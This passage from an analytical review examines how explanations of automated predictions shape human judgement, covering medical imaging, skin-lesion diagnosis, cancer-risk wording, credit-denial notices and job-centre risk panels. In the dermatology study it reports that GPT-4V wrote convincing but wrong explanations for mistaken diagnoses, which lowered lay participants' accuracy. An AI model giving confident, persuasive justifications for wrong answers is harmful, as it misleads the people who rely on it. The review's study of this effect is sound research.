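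The gains are also inconsistent. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. There is reasonable evidence that explanations help some clinicians with some diagnoses, but very little that they do so by exposing the model's mistakes.

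### Explanations in words

Clinicians seem to find written medical reasons more persuasive than charts. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about patients described to them, before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP values, or with both SHAP values and a clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it included the clinical explanation, and those who accepted it more also tended to rate it higher for trust, satisfaction and usability.

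The study did not measure whether accepting the advice led to better decisions, or what clinicians believed about causes. A clinical explanation gives medical grounds for a recommendation, so it may encourage a causal reading more than a bar chart does. It also gives more information, and that alone might explain the higher acceptance.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, separated the effects of correct and wrong advice. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI system was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some people also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language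 model that can process images.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, because the system was right five times out of six. If the effects in the last row stayed the same, a system with written explanations would improve lay people's average accuracy whenever it was right more than about 61% of the time. But average accuracy counts all errors equally, and mistaking a melanoma for a mole is far worse than the reverse.

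GPT-4V wrote explanations for another model's predictions, including the wrong ones. In one case, that model mistook a harmless but unusual mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, so the explanation sounded right to people who didn't know how often harmless moles are also asymmetric. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made GPT-4V sound more confident.

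In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without help, and AI predictions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy. Xu told Columbia DBMI, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, that experts can evaluate an explanation against what they know, but for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence.

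This is plausible, but the results support it less than they first appear to. Doctors who are right only 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, and a doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI system's wrong diagnosis would not have changed the figures. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the system more than the physicians did. However, the researchers counted people as deferential if they answered correctly only when the system was right. That would include a doctor who ignored the system but found the other cases too difficult.

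In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians' accuracy rose most, by 25.8 points, when they got a prediction without an explanation. It rose by 17.7 points with a written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations helped physicians be more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the system's answer before forming their own.

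Both experiments measured accuracy and confidence, but neither included questions about causes. The harm came from believing a wrong prediction. False causal beliefs are a lesser danger with skin lesions, because an irregular border is a sign of melanoma and nobody would expect changing it to cure the disease.

### What patients make of "increased this risk by"

Readers can more easily misread an explanation as causal with QCancer, a tool that predicts a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms, habits and other details. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained its predictions in sentences such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111%". One fictional patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimated her risk of stomach or gullet cancer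 at 31.9%.

The percentages came from a method called Occlusion-1, which changes one feature to a healthy baseline value, leaves the others as they are and records how far the predicted risk falls. Subtracting each figure from 31.9% gives the risk that QCancer would have predicted after that change:

| Feature | "Increased this risk by" | Predicted risk with only this feature changed |
|---|---|---|
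| Difficulty swallowing | 30.8 points | 1.1% |
| Age 65 instead of 40 | 28.7 points | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | 22.1 points | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoking | 17.7 points | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | 11.3 points | 20.6% |

The increases add up to more than 110 points, so they can't be portions of a 31.9% risk. The sentences also use the same verb for causes and symptoms. Smoking can cause these cancers, but difficulty swallowing can be caused by a tumour, and a treatment that made swallowing easier would not remove the tumour. "This risk" means the predicted risk, but a worried patient could easily take it to mean the chance of having cancer.

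Rago and colleagues showed explanations like these to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students in the UK. Everyone saw a SHAP chart, and each person also saw the Occlusion-1 results either as a chart or as sentences. Both groups felt they understood the sentences better than the SHAP chart. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding at 6.6 on average for the sentences and 5.6 for the SHAP chart, and the students rated theirs at 6.7 and 6.2. The public also trusted the sentences more than the SHAP chart, but the difference was not clear among students.

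Participants then had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, so guessing would give a success rate of 25%. Among the public, the typical success rate was about 32% for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1. Among the students, it was about 24% for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1, and only this last result was reliably better than guessing. The descriptions were fairly abstract, so some people may have understood more than the test showed. Still, the sentences made people feel that they understood, and the test gave no clear evidence that they did.

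The study measured trust and understanding of the model, and none of the four descriptions was about causes in the world, so it can't show how many patients would think that treating their indigestion would reduce their cancer risk. Explanations may also have less influence on experienced doctors. Rago and colleagues describe earlier research in which British general practitioners reversed their decision on whether to refer a patient only 3% of the time after seeing a QCancer score. In a follow-up, adding a chart of the factors made them no more likely to trust or use the tool.

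### A treatment that did nothing

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which doctors did have to judge a cause directly, though the experiments tested AI labels rather than explanations. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with a drug not yet proven effective. They saw 60 fictional patients one at a time, each labeled by an AI system as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

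The labels were meaningless, and recovery rates didn't depend on them. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating, 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

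| Experiment | Patient's label | Share given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug | Lowly sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Lowly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Vinas and colleagues suggest that the labels affected the ratings by changing whom the doctors treated. In the second experiment, a typical doctor gave the useless drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. The drug would seem effective to a doctor who didn't notice that about five of the seven untreated patients also recovered. But the choice of whom to treat can't be the whole explanation. The same doctor left about 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover. That should have been enough to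 raise doubts, yet the average rating for that group was still 47.

The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70 in both experiments, the same as the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some doctors may have reported that percentage and not compared it with what happened without the drug. If so, they may have misunderstood the question or made the mistake the experiment was designed to detect.

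This is good evidence that a label can change what doctors believe about a treatment, since the two groups of patients differed only in their labels. There was no comparison group without labels, so the results do not show that AI caused the belief in the useless drug. People often overestimate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, and the researchers chose a high recovery rate for that reason. In the first experiment, doctors who considered the AI system more reliable were not clearly more influenced by its labels.

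The doctors knew nothing about how the system worked or whether anyone had tested it, and they had no medical history to compare with the labels. A list of factors beside each label would have given them something to question, but it could also have given them a reason to believe that the two groups really differed, making the recoveries even easier to overlook.

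## What do borrowers learn from the reasons given for a credit decision?

The doctors in the drug experiment saw a label but no reasons for it, whereas lenders in the United States must tell rejected loan applicants why they were turned down. Congress added this requirement in 1976 when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending.

### What US lenders have to disclose

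Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific "principal reasons" for turning someone down. Failing to reach the qualifying score doesn't count as a reason. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors in that system, and must name every factor that was a principal reason.

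The lender must make true claims about the model but doesn't have to show that a factor has anything to do with repaying a loan. In the commentary's example, a lender that scores people on the age of their car must give "age of automobile" as the reason in the notice, even if the applicant can't see how a car's age predicts creditworthiness.

The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice may read "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people will correctly guess that the period was too short, but the direction is harder to guess for the age of a car. An old car might suggest that money is short, and a new one might suggest a large car loan. Xuan and colleagues found that people often infer a direction even when an explanation leaves it out.

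An applicant may also receive two lists, one giving the principal reasons for the lender's decision and the other giving the "key factors" that lowered her credit score. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and those factors. The commentary doesn't let lenders substitute either list for the other. A lender could deny someone a loan because she had been in her job only a short time, and tell her in the same letter that high card balances lowered her credit score.

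### How a lender chooses the main reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons from a scoring system, and allows any other that gives similar results. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below applicants in general. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 200 points and plans to give two reasons:

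| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of accounts | 30 | 45 | 48 |
| Card balances | 40 | 42 | 70 |
| Missed payments | 60 | 62 | 77 |
| Time in current job | 45 | 53 | 55 |
| Total | 175 | 202 | 250 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant falls furthest short on the age of her accounts (15 points) and her time in the job (8 points). Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest short on card balances (30 points) and the age of her accounts (18 points). The lender could comply with the rules by giving either pair of reasons, but she would learn from the first that she needs to wait and from the second that paying off her cards could help.

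The advice to wait would also disappoint her. If she raised her points on both factors in that letter to the average for people who just passed, she would gain 23 points and reach 198, still a refusal. Raising her points for card balances to the average for all applicants would take her to 205. A principal reason identifies a large shortfall, but closing it may not be enough for approval.

### Accurate reasons and useful lessons

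Lawmakers wanted the notices to help people improve their credit. In its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB quotes a 1983 appeals court ruling that the requirement to give reasons serves "the twin goals of consumer protection and education". Lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can correct mistakes in their records or take steps to improve their credit.

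Telling applicants accurately why the model made its decision does much to prevent discrimination and correct mistakes. If the notice cites unpaid debts and the applicant has none, she knows her file is wrong. But to raise her score, she needs to know which change would raise it and by how much. She also needs to know what makes people repay if she wants to become a safer borrower, because a change that raises her score may not make her one. For example, if the score depends on the age of her car, buying a newer one on credit could raise it but leave her with less money to repay the loan.

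Lenders can't solve this by giving a more sensible-sounding reason. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) considers an algorithm that rejects someone because of their profession. A notice citing "insufficient projected income" would probably not comply, even if the lender believed profession mattered because it affects future earnings. The CFPB preferred the factor the algorithm used, even though income is a more plausible cause of repayment. That seems right, because a lender's guess about why a factor works may be wrong and could conceal discrimination. But the applicant still has to work out what the accurate reason means for her.

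More specific reasons can also make it easier for borrowers to raise their scores without improving their finances. Under the same circular, "purchasing history" would be too vague a reason if a lender had cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited credit partly because of purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A cardholder who learned this could start paying cash at those places and would then look safer to the company, even though their finances were the same.

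### Which rules are still in force

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, according to its notice *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The Maine Credit Union League's *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* lists the 2022 circular on complex algorithms among them, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of the documents in its notice.

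Even after the withdrawal, lenders with complicated models must still give specific, accurate reasons. That duty comes from the Act and Regulation B; the circulars were statements of policy that imposed no duties of their own. The passages about factors actually scored and "age of automobile" also remain in the official commentary. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's public position that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its model is too opaque to understand, along with the CFPB's examples of reasons that are too vague.

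Regulation B changed in July 2026, but the official summary of the final rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), doesn't mention notices. It covers special lending programmes, the discouragement of applicants and disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group more than others. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB now holds that the Act doesn't make lenders liable for disparate impact.

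This may weaken the protection the notices are meant to give. Learning that a lender used a proxy for race or sex is less useful to an applicant if she must also show that the lender meant to discriminate. Proxies remain a concern, however. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported in November that the Federal Reserve had warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices.

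### Explanations under EU and Colorado law

EU law puts more emphasis on whether the person can understand the explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's creditworthiness too low.

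The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the company had applied to the customer's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell customers how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

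The Court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation. It could help the applicant in the points example more than a US notice would, because it would tell her whether paying off her cards was enough. But in Tešić and Hahn's experiment, counterfactual explanations made people more willing to recommend office plants and smart watches. That experiment was about salaries, so the effect may be different for credit. Still, the Court's ruling requires a company to explain only how it used the data, and the company can do that without knowing whether any of the data affect repayment.

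Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act's duties for those uses were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it arguably already applies, but the right may be hard to use until the rest of the rules for high-risk systems take effect, because it depends on a system being high-risk.

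The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* amends state law from 1 January 2027. A lender will have 30 days to contact a consumer after an automated system has materially influenced a decision against them. The lender must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, explain how to ask for more information, and set out the consumer's rights. Consumers can have inaccurate personal data corrected, but not a score or a prediction, and can have a person reconsider the decision where "commercially reasonable".

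The Act doesn't list reasons among the things the consumer must receive, but the human reviewer must have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the system's output. The state's draft rules of August 2026 went further and would have required employers to describe the principal reasons "with specificity" and without vague language, according to the law firm Ogletree. PYMNTS reported on 2 December 2026, in *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, that Colorado had adopted its rules.

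A lender's federal notice also counts under Colorado's law, but only if it meets the state's requirements. The American Financial Services Association, which represents lenders, welcomed the proposed rules' standards for such notices in its *AFSA Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026). A lender could satisfy the Act's disclosure section without telling a borrower whether a factor is a cause of default or a proxy for a cause.

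### Can people use an explanation to spot a wrong decision?

All these laws assume that people can do something useful with an explanation. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could use one to challenge a mistaken decision. They recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific for the study, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published.

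Participants imagined being the applicant in five credit applications. For each, they saw the applicant's details, the decision and an explanation, and chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. They knew that the lender had used an algorithm that could make mistakes, and they earned money for each correct answer. The researchers had built their own simple algorithm from real credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. They counted a decision as correct if it matched their algorithm's prediction.

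Each participant saw one of four explanations, chosen at random:

- a description of all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants
- a list of only the features that the algorithm used, with the importance of each and whether it raised or lowered the chance of approval
- a combination of the two, again limited to the features that the algorithm used
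- the same combination with the exact decision rule added.

Two of the five decisions were correct, and three were mistaken rejections. In one of these, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, recent debt collection accounts were the algorithm's only reason for rejecting someone who had an income of £180,000 and was using only 11% of their available credit. In the third, the algorithm did not consider income when it rejected someone who earned £280,000. The table shows the results for people who saw the data description, and the percentage-point difference for each of the other groups.

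| | Data description | Features | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejection based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Rejection based too much on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Rejection that ignored a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
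| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Explaining the algorithm made people slightly better at finding the false record, unless they also saw the rule. It made them much worse at noticing that the algorithm's reasoning was poor. Yet they were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and more of them thought they had enough information (74% to 78%, compared with 62%).

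Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see how an algorithm works may check whether it followed its own logic and forget to ask whether the logic makes sense. Consistent with this, adding the decision rule to the combined explanation, with nothing else changed, reduced correct judgements from 71% to 59% for the rejection based on one feature, and from 36% to 31% for the rejection that ignored income.

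The idea explains the other differences less well. People who saw the data description could compare an income of £280,000 with the average for past applicants. The other explanations covered only the features the algorithm used, so they gave people less reason to think about income. Some of the 11-point gap may therefore come from what the list of features left out rather than from what it told people about the algorithm.

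Every group received an explanation, so the study can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. It also tested each kind of mistake with only one case. Participants who accepted the rejection of a high earner with recent debt collection accounts may have been reasonable, since a cautious lender might make the same decision.

The explanations taught people about the algorithm. Of the people who saw the data description, 67% could identify the most important feature, and the other three explanations raised this by 16 to 18 percentage points. Between 86% and 88% of each group understood that having fewer debt collection accounts made approval more likely. But every question was about the algorithm, the decision or people's opinion of the information. No question covered what causes missed payments or what an applicant should do, so the study didn't measure causal beliefs.

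The study gives a reason to worry about US notices, which also name a few factors the lender scored and leave out the rest. Such a notice may help a borrower spot a debt that isn't hers, but it gives her little reason to ask why the lender ignored her savings. The effect could be smaller with real notices, since they contain much less detail and borrowers know their own finances far better than participants know a fictional applicant's.

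### What a short list of reasons takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the American and counterfactual approaches share a weakness. Both explain a decision by highlighting a few features and withholding the others. This lets a lender explain a complicated model without revealing it, but the explanation helps the applicant only if several assumptions hold.

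One assumption behind these reasons is that a change in a feature, such as income, corresponds to something a person can do. But features rarely change one at a time. An applicant who learns that her income is too low might take a better-paid job and lose the points she had for ten years with the same employer. The reason she was given was correct about her income but left out her length of employment, which had been helping her score.

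A counterfactual tool usually looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which may not be the easiest change for the borrower. To find it, the tool has to compare, say, $3,000 of income with two more years at the same address. It can scale each feature by how much it varies among past applicants, but that doesn't measure effort. An extra $3,000 a year may take one worker a few more shifts and be out of reach for another who looks after a sick parent. The change may also affect parts of the borrower's life unrelated to the loan.

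The explanation also depends on the assumptions that the lender won't change the model before the applicant returns, and that increasing something that counts in the applicant's favor never lowers the score. In the example from Günther and colleagues, the woman who saved for two years was relying on both.

Barocas and colleagues see no easy solution. To recommend changes that suit a particular borrower, a lender would need to know much more about her life, so respecting her freedom to choose would mean intruding on her privacy. If the lender doesn't ask, it has to decide for her which features to mention, which gives it a good deal of power because many different explanations of the same decision can be true. In the points example, a lender that sells debt consolidation loans might prefer the method that puts card balances first.

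Publishing the whole model would remove some of this power, but the lender would lose its trade secrets and applicants could game the score more easily. The UK experiment also suggests that more detail about the rules can make people worse at questioning them. The critique is therefore a better argument for controlling how lenders choose reasons than for publishing the whole model. Most of the critique is about whether advice will get an applicant the loan, but an explanation could meet every one of these assumptions and still recommend a change that doesn't improve their ability to repay.

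### Getting the loan and becoming likelier to repay it

The distressed borrower who set up automatic bill payment lowered her score without lowering her risk. Whether recourse improves anything depends on the action a person takes as well as the feature that changes, as the example of another invented lender shows.

Suppose repayment depends on whether borrowers have at least $150 left at the end of each month. Of those with this surplus, 5% default, compared with 30% of those without it. The lender can't see the surplus, but it can see bank balances. Among applicants with at least $2,000 in the bank, 90% have the surplus, so 7.5% default. Among applicants with less, only 20% have it, so 25% default. The balance has no effect of its own on repayment. The lender's model predicts a 7.5% default rate for the first group and 25% for the second, and the lender approves anyone with a predicted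 rate below 10%.

A lender refuses a loan to an applicant who has $500 in the bank and nothing left over each month. The lender correctly explains, using a counterfactual, that she would have got the loan with $2,000 in her account.

| What she does | Predicted risk | True risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 30% | Refused |
| Borrows $1,500 from her brother for a week | 7.5% | 30% | Approved |
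| Cuts her spending by $150 a month and saves it for ten months | 7.5% | 5% | Approved |
| Cuts her spending by $150 a month and reapplies at once | 25% | 5% | Refused |

Borrowing from her brother and saving for ten months produce the same bank balance, so the model treats them the same and the explanation recommends both equally. Borrowing is much quicker. The last row shows the reverse problem, where she has become a safe borrower but nothing the lender measures has changed yet.

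Raising a score without becoming a safer borrower is not always cheating. Like the forgetful late payers, some applicants with low balances are already safe borrowers, and moving money from another account would only correct their score. But for someone with no surplus, approval means a loan she has a 30% chance of defaulting on, which could leave her worse off than the refusal did.

The trick also stops working if enough people use it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants have the $2,000 and the other 600 all borrow it for a week. Now everyone has the balance, and 18% would default, the same share as before. When the lender refits its model to the new records, the balance no longer predicts anything. The model gives everyone a risk of 18%, and the lender refuses them all, including the 400 it would have approved at the start.

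*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) proposes looking for an action that is likely to change the outcome, here repayment, with the least burden on the person, whereas ordinary recourse methods look for an action that changes the model's decision. In the example, ICR would start with what causes default, estimate how each possible action would affect the monthly surplus, and rule out the loan from the brother because it would leave the surplus at zero. It would then recommend cutting spending.

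The lender's model would still refuse her if she reapplied at once, so König and colleagues also change how the lender predicts risk after someone has followed the advice, using knowledge of the action and its effects. If that causal knowledge is correct, a person who has probably improved will probably get the loan. But lenders seldom know what makes people default or how much each action would help. If the lender wrongly believed that bank balances cause repayment, the method would recommend borrowing from the brother, and its advice would seem more authoritative than a reason code.

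More modestly, the lender could measure something closer to the cause. The 2023 circular quotes a joint statement by US regulators that cash-flow data, which show how people manage their money, may carry lower risks than other kinds of data. If the model used the applicant's monthly surplus, her spending cuts could count in her favour within a few months, and the loan from her brother would make no difference. The principal reason for a refusal would be that she had too little left after paying her bills. That would accurately describe what the lender scored, and acting on it would make her more likely to repay.

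## How do managers and caseworkers use the factors shown to them?

Unlike borrowers, who read reasons about themselves, managers and caseworkers read reasons about other people and then decide how much help or money those people get. Many of them want a list of the factors behind a prediction. According to MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, staff who screen calls for a child welfare department in Colorado cared more about how each factor, such as a child's age, influenced a prediction than about how the model worked. The best evidence on how caseworkers use these lists comes from job centres in Portugal.

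### The "main factors" panel in Portuguese job centres

The Portuguese public employment service, IEFP, tries to identify people likely to be out of work for a year or more so that it can help them early. In *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment*, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya, Chen and colleagues report from interviews that some IEFP counsellors didn't understand their existing risk score and ignored it. The researchers built a new model from the records of 3.5 million people and designed a dashboard that listed each person's SHAP factors, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. They hoped the list would lead to more personal help and give job seekers "actionable recourse". Recourse depends on knowing which changes would lower a person's risk, but the model had learned only associations.

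From October 2019 to June 2020, researchers tried out such a model in six job centres. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) examined how confident the counsellors were in their judgements. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) examined whether those judgements proved right.

When someone registered as unemployed, the counsellor saw a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high. In three centres, chosen at random, the 79 counsellors also saw a panel headed "Principais Factores" (main factors) listing six features. If the rating was high, these were the six that raised the risk most. The 77 counsellors in the other three centres saw no panel. Every counsellor then kept the rating or replaced it, and stated their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers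 collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

### Confidence and accuracy

The 2022 paper predicted that counsellors would feel more confident when the panel agreed with their own ideas about unemployment. The researchers inferred those ideas statistically from the seven features that best explained the counsellors' final ratings. These features included being over 56 and having left a job because the contract ended. The table shows average confidence, calculated from the paper's regression results. For counsellors who didn't see the panel, the columns refer to what it would have listed.

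| | None of the seven features listed | Four or more listed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the panel | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| With the panel | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Wan and colleagues emphasise the difference in counsellors' confidence between cases with familiar factors and cases with none, which the panel shifted by 0.28 points in favour of familiar factors. Most of this shift came from counsellors feeling less sure when the panel listed no familiar factors, and the panel barely raised their confidence when it did list them. The shift was only 0.03 points when the comparison group included cases with one or two familiar factors.

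It's also doubtful that the seven features represent the counsellors' own ideas. Counsellors chose their ratings after seeing the model's, and five of the seven features are also on the 2024 paper's list of features that best explain the model's ratings. Some of the apparent agreement between the counsellors and the panel may therefore come from the model's influence on the counsellors' ratings.

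The 2024 paper looked instead for disagreement between the model and counsellors. In the centres without the panel, the model tended to rate graduates as higher-risk than otherwise similar people, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings. Wan and colleagues inferred that counsellors thought a college education protected people from long-term unemployment. They then compared the accuracy of final ratings with and without the panel in the 5,728 cases the model had rated high-risk, adjusting for the risk score and the date. The table gives the difference the panel made, again calculated from the regression results.

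| | Panel did not list college education | Panel listed college education |
|---|---|---|
| All high-risk ratings | −3.5 points | −13.9 points |
| Ratings the counsellor kept | −2.4 points | −7.3 points |
| Ratings the counsellor lowered | +2.3 points | −19.2 points |

Listing college education was associated with an extra loss of about ten percentage points, mostly in cases where the counsellor overruled the model. The counsellors' view of graduates had some basis. In most cases handled without the panel, lowered ratings were right 43 percentage points less often than kept ones. The gap was only 16 points in cases where the panel would have listed college education.

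The last two rows need caution, because the panel may have changed which ratings counsellors chose to lower. The help people receive may also distort the measure of accuracy. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes how the agency uses the risk system to allocate resources. If a counsellor lowers someone's rating and then offers less help, that person may stay unemployed for longer, which makes the lower rating look wrong. This could happen with or without the panel, so it would explain the difference between the groups only if the panel also changed how much help people got.

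An overall report on the same trial, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), found much smaller effects. The explanations slightly increased confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. Both findings can be true, since a loss among graduates may disappear in an average over everyone. But the large effect concerns one feature in one part of the data, and the researchers chose that feature using the trial's own data, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

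### Did the list suggest a false cause?

Wan and colleagues think a counsellor can easily misread a panel that lists "college education" under a high-risk rating. The panel explains only the rating, but she may take it to mean that a degree keeps people out of work. They think that because this contradicts what she already believes, she concentrates on it, gives the degree too much weight, and pays less attention to the person's other circumstances.

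The results fit this account, but counsellors who never thought about causes could have produced them too. A counsellor who believes that graduates usually find work has reason to overrule a graduate's high-risk rating, whether or not she thinks the degree itself helps. The experiment recorded ratings and confidence, but not beliefs about what causes long-term unemployment.

The panel may have had this effect simply by drawing counsellors' attention to the person's degree, one of the 95 features the model used. A panel that highlighted the degree without linking it to the risk would have tested this. When the panel listed college education and counsellors kept the high-risk rating, they were about 0.17 points more confident than counsellors without the panel. This counts slightly against the attention explanation, because a reminder of something they considered reassuring should have made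 them less confident. Perhaps some counsellors concluded from the panel that degrees go with long unemployment, while others rejected the idea and overruled the rating.

Workload is hard to rule out as an explanation. Counsellors in the two groups had similar ages, education and experience, but they saw different numbers of people each month. Overworked counsellors would probably make more mistakes about everyone, not especially about graduates, so workload is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, they might also rely more on rules of thumb, including the one about graduates. Each group had only three centres, so a local difference like this could affect the results a good deal, even with thousands of individual ratings.

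Caseworkers may also respond to how a prediction makes them look. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014, in which 86 caseworkers dealt with 3,183 job seekers. For a random half of the cases, the caseworkers saw a predicted length of unemployment on a coloured barometer, without a list of factors. The employment service wanted them to give more help to people predicted to be unemployed for a long time, but they instead became more likely to arrange an early second meeting with people predicted to be unemployed for a short time.

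Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers feared blame if someone with a good forecast stayed unemployed, since their supervisors monitor results. Without predictions, caseworkers didn't hold more early meetings with the people they themselves expected to find work quickly, so a general preference for easy cases doesn't explain the results well. The fear of blame is still an interpretation. In Portugal, both groups saw the predictions, so pressure from the score alone can't account for the difference between them. But the Swiss results show that a prediction can redirect caseworkers' effort even without a causal explanation.

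A study of a fashion company suggests another explanation, which doesn't depend on a false belief about the world. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two models that recommended how many products to send to each shop. The models performed about equally well, but when employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations and made better decisions with the one they couldn't interpret. After interviewing 14 people at the company, the researchers concluded that employees rejected the interpretable model's advice because they overestimated how well they understood the processes involved. A Portuguese counsellor who saw "college education" could likewise have thought she had found a fault in the model.

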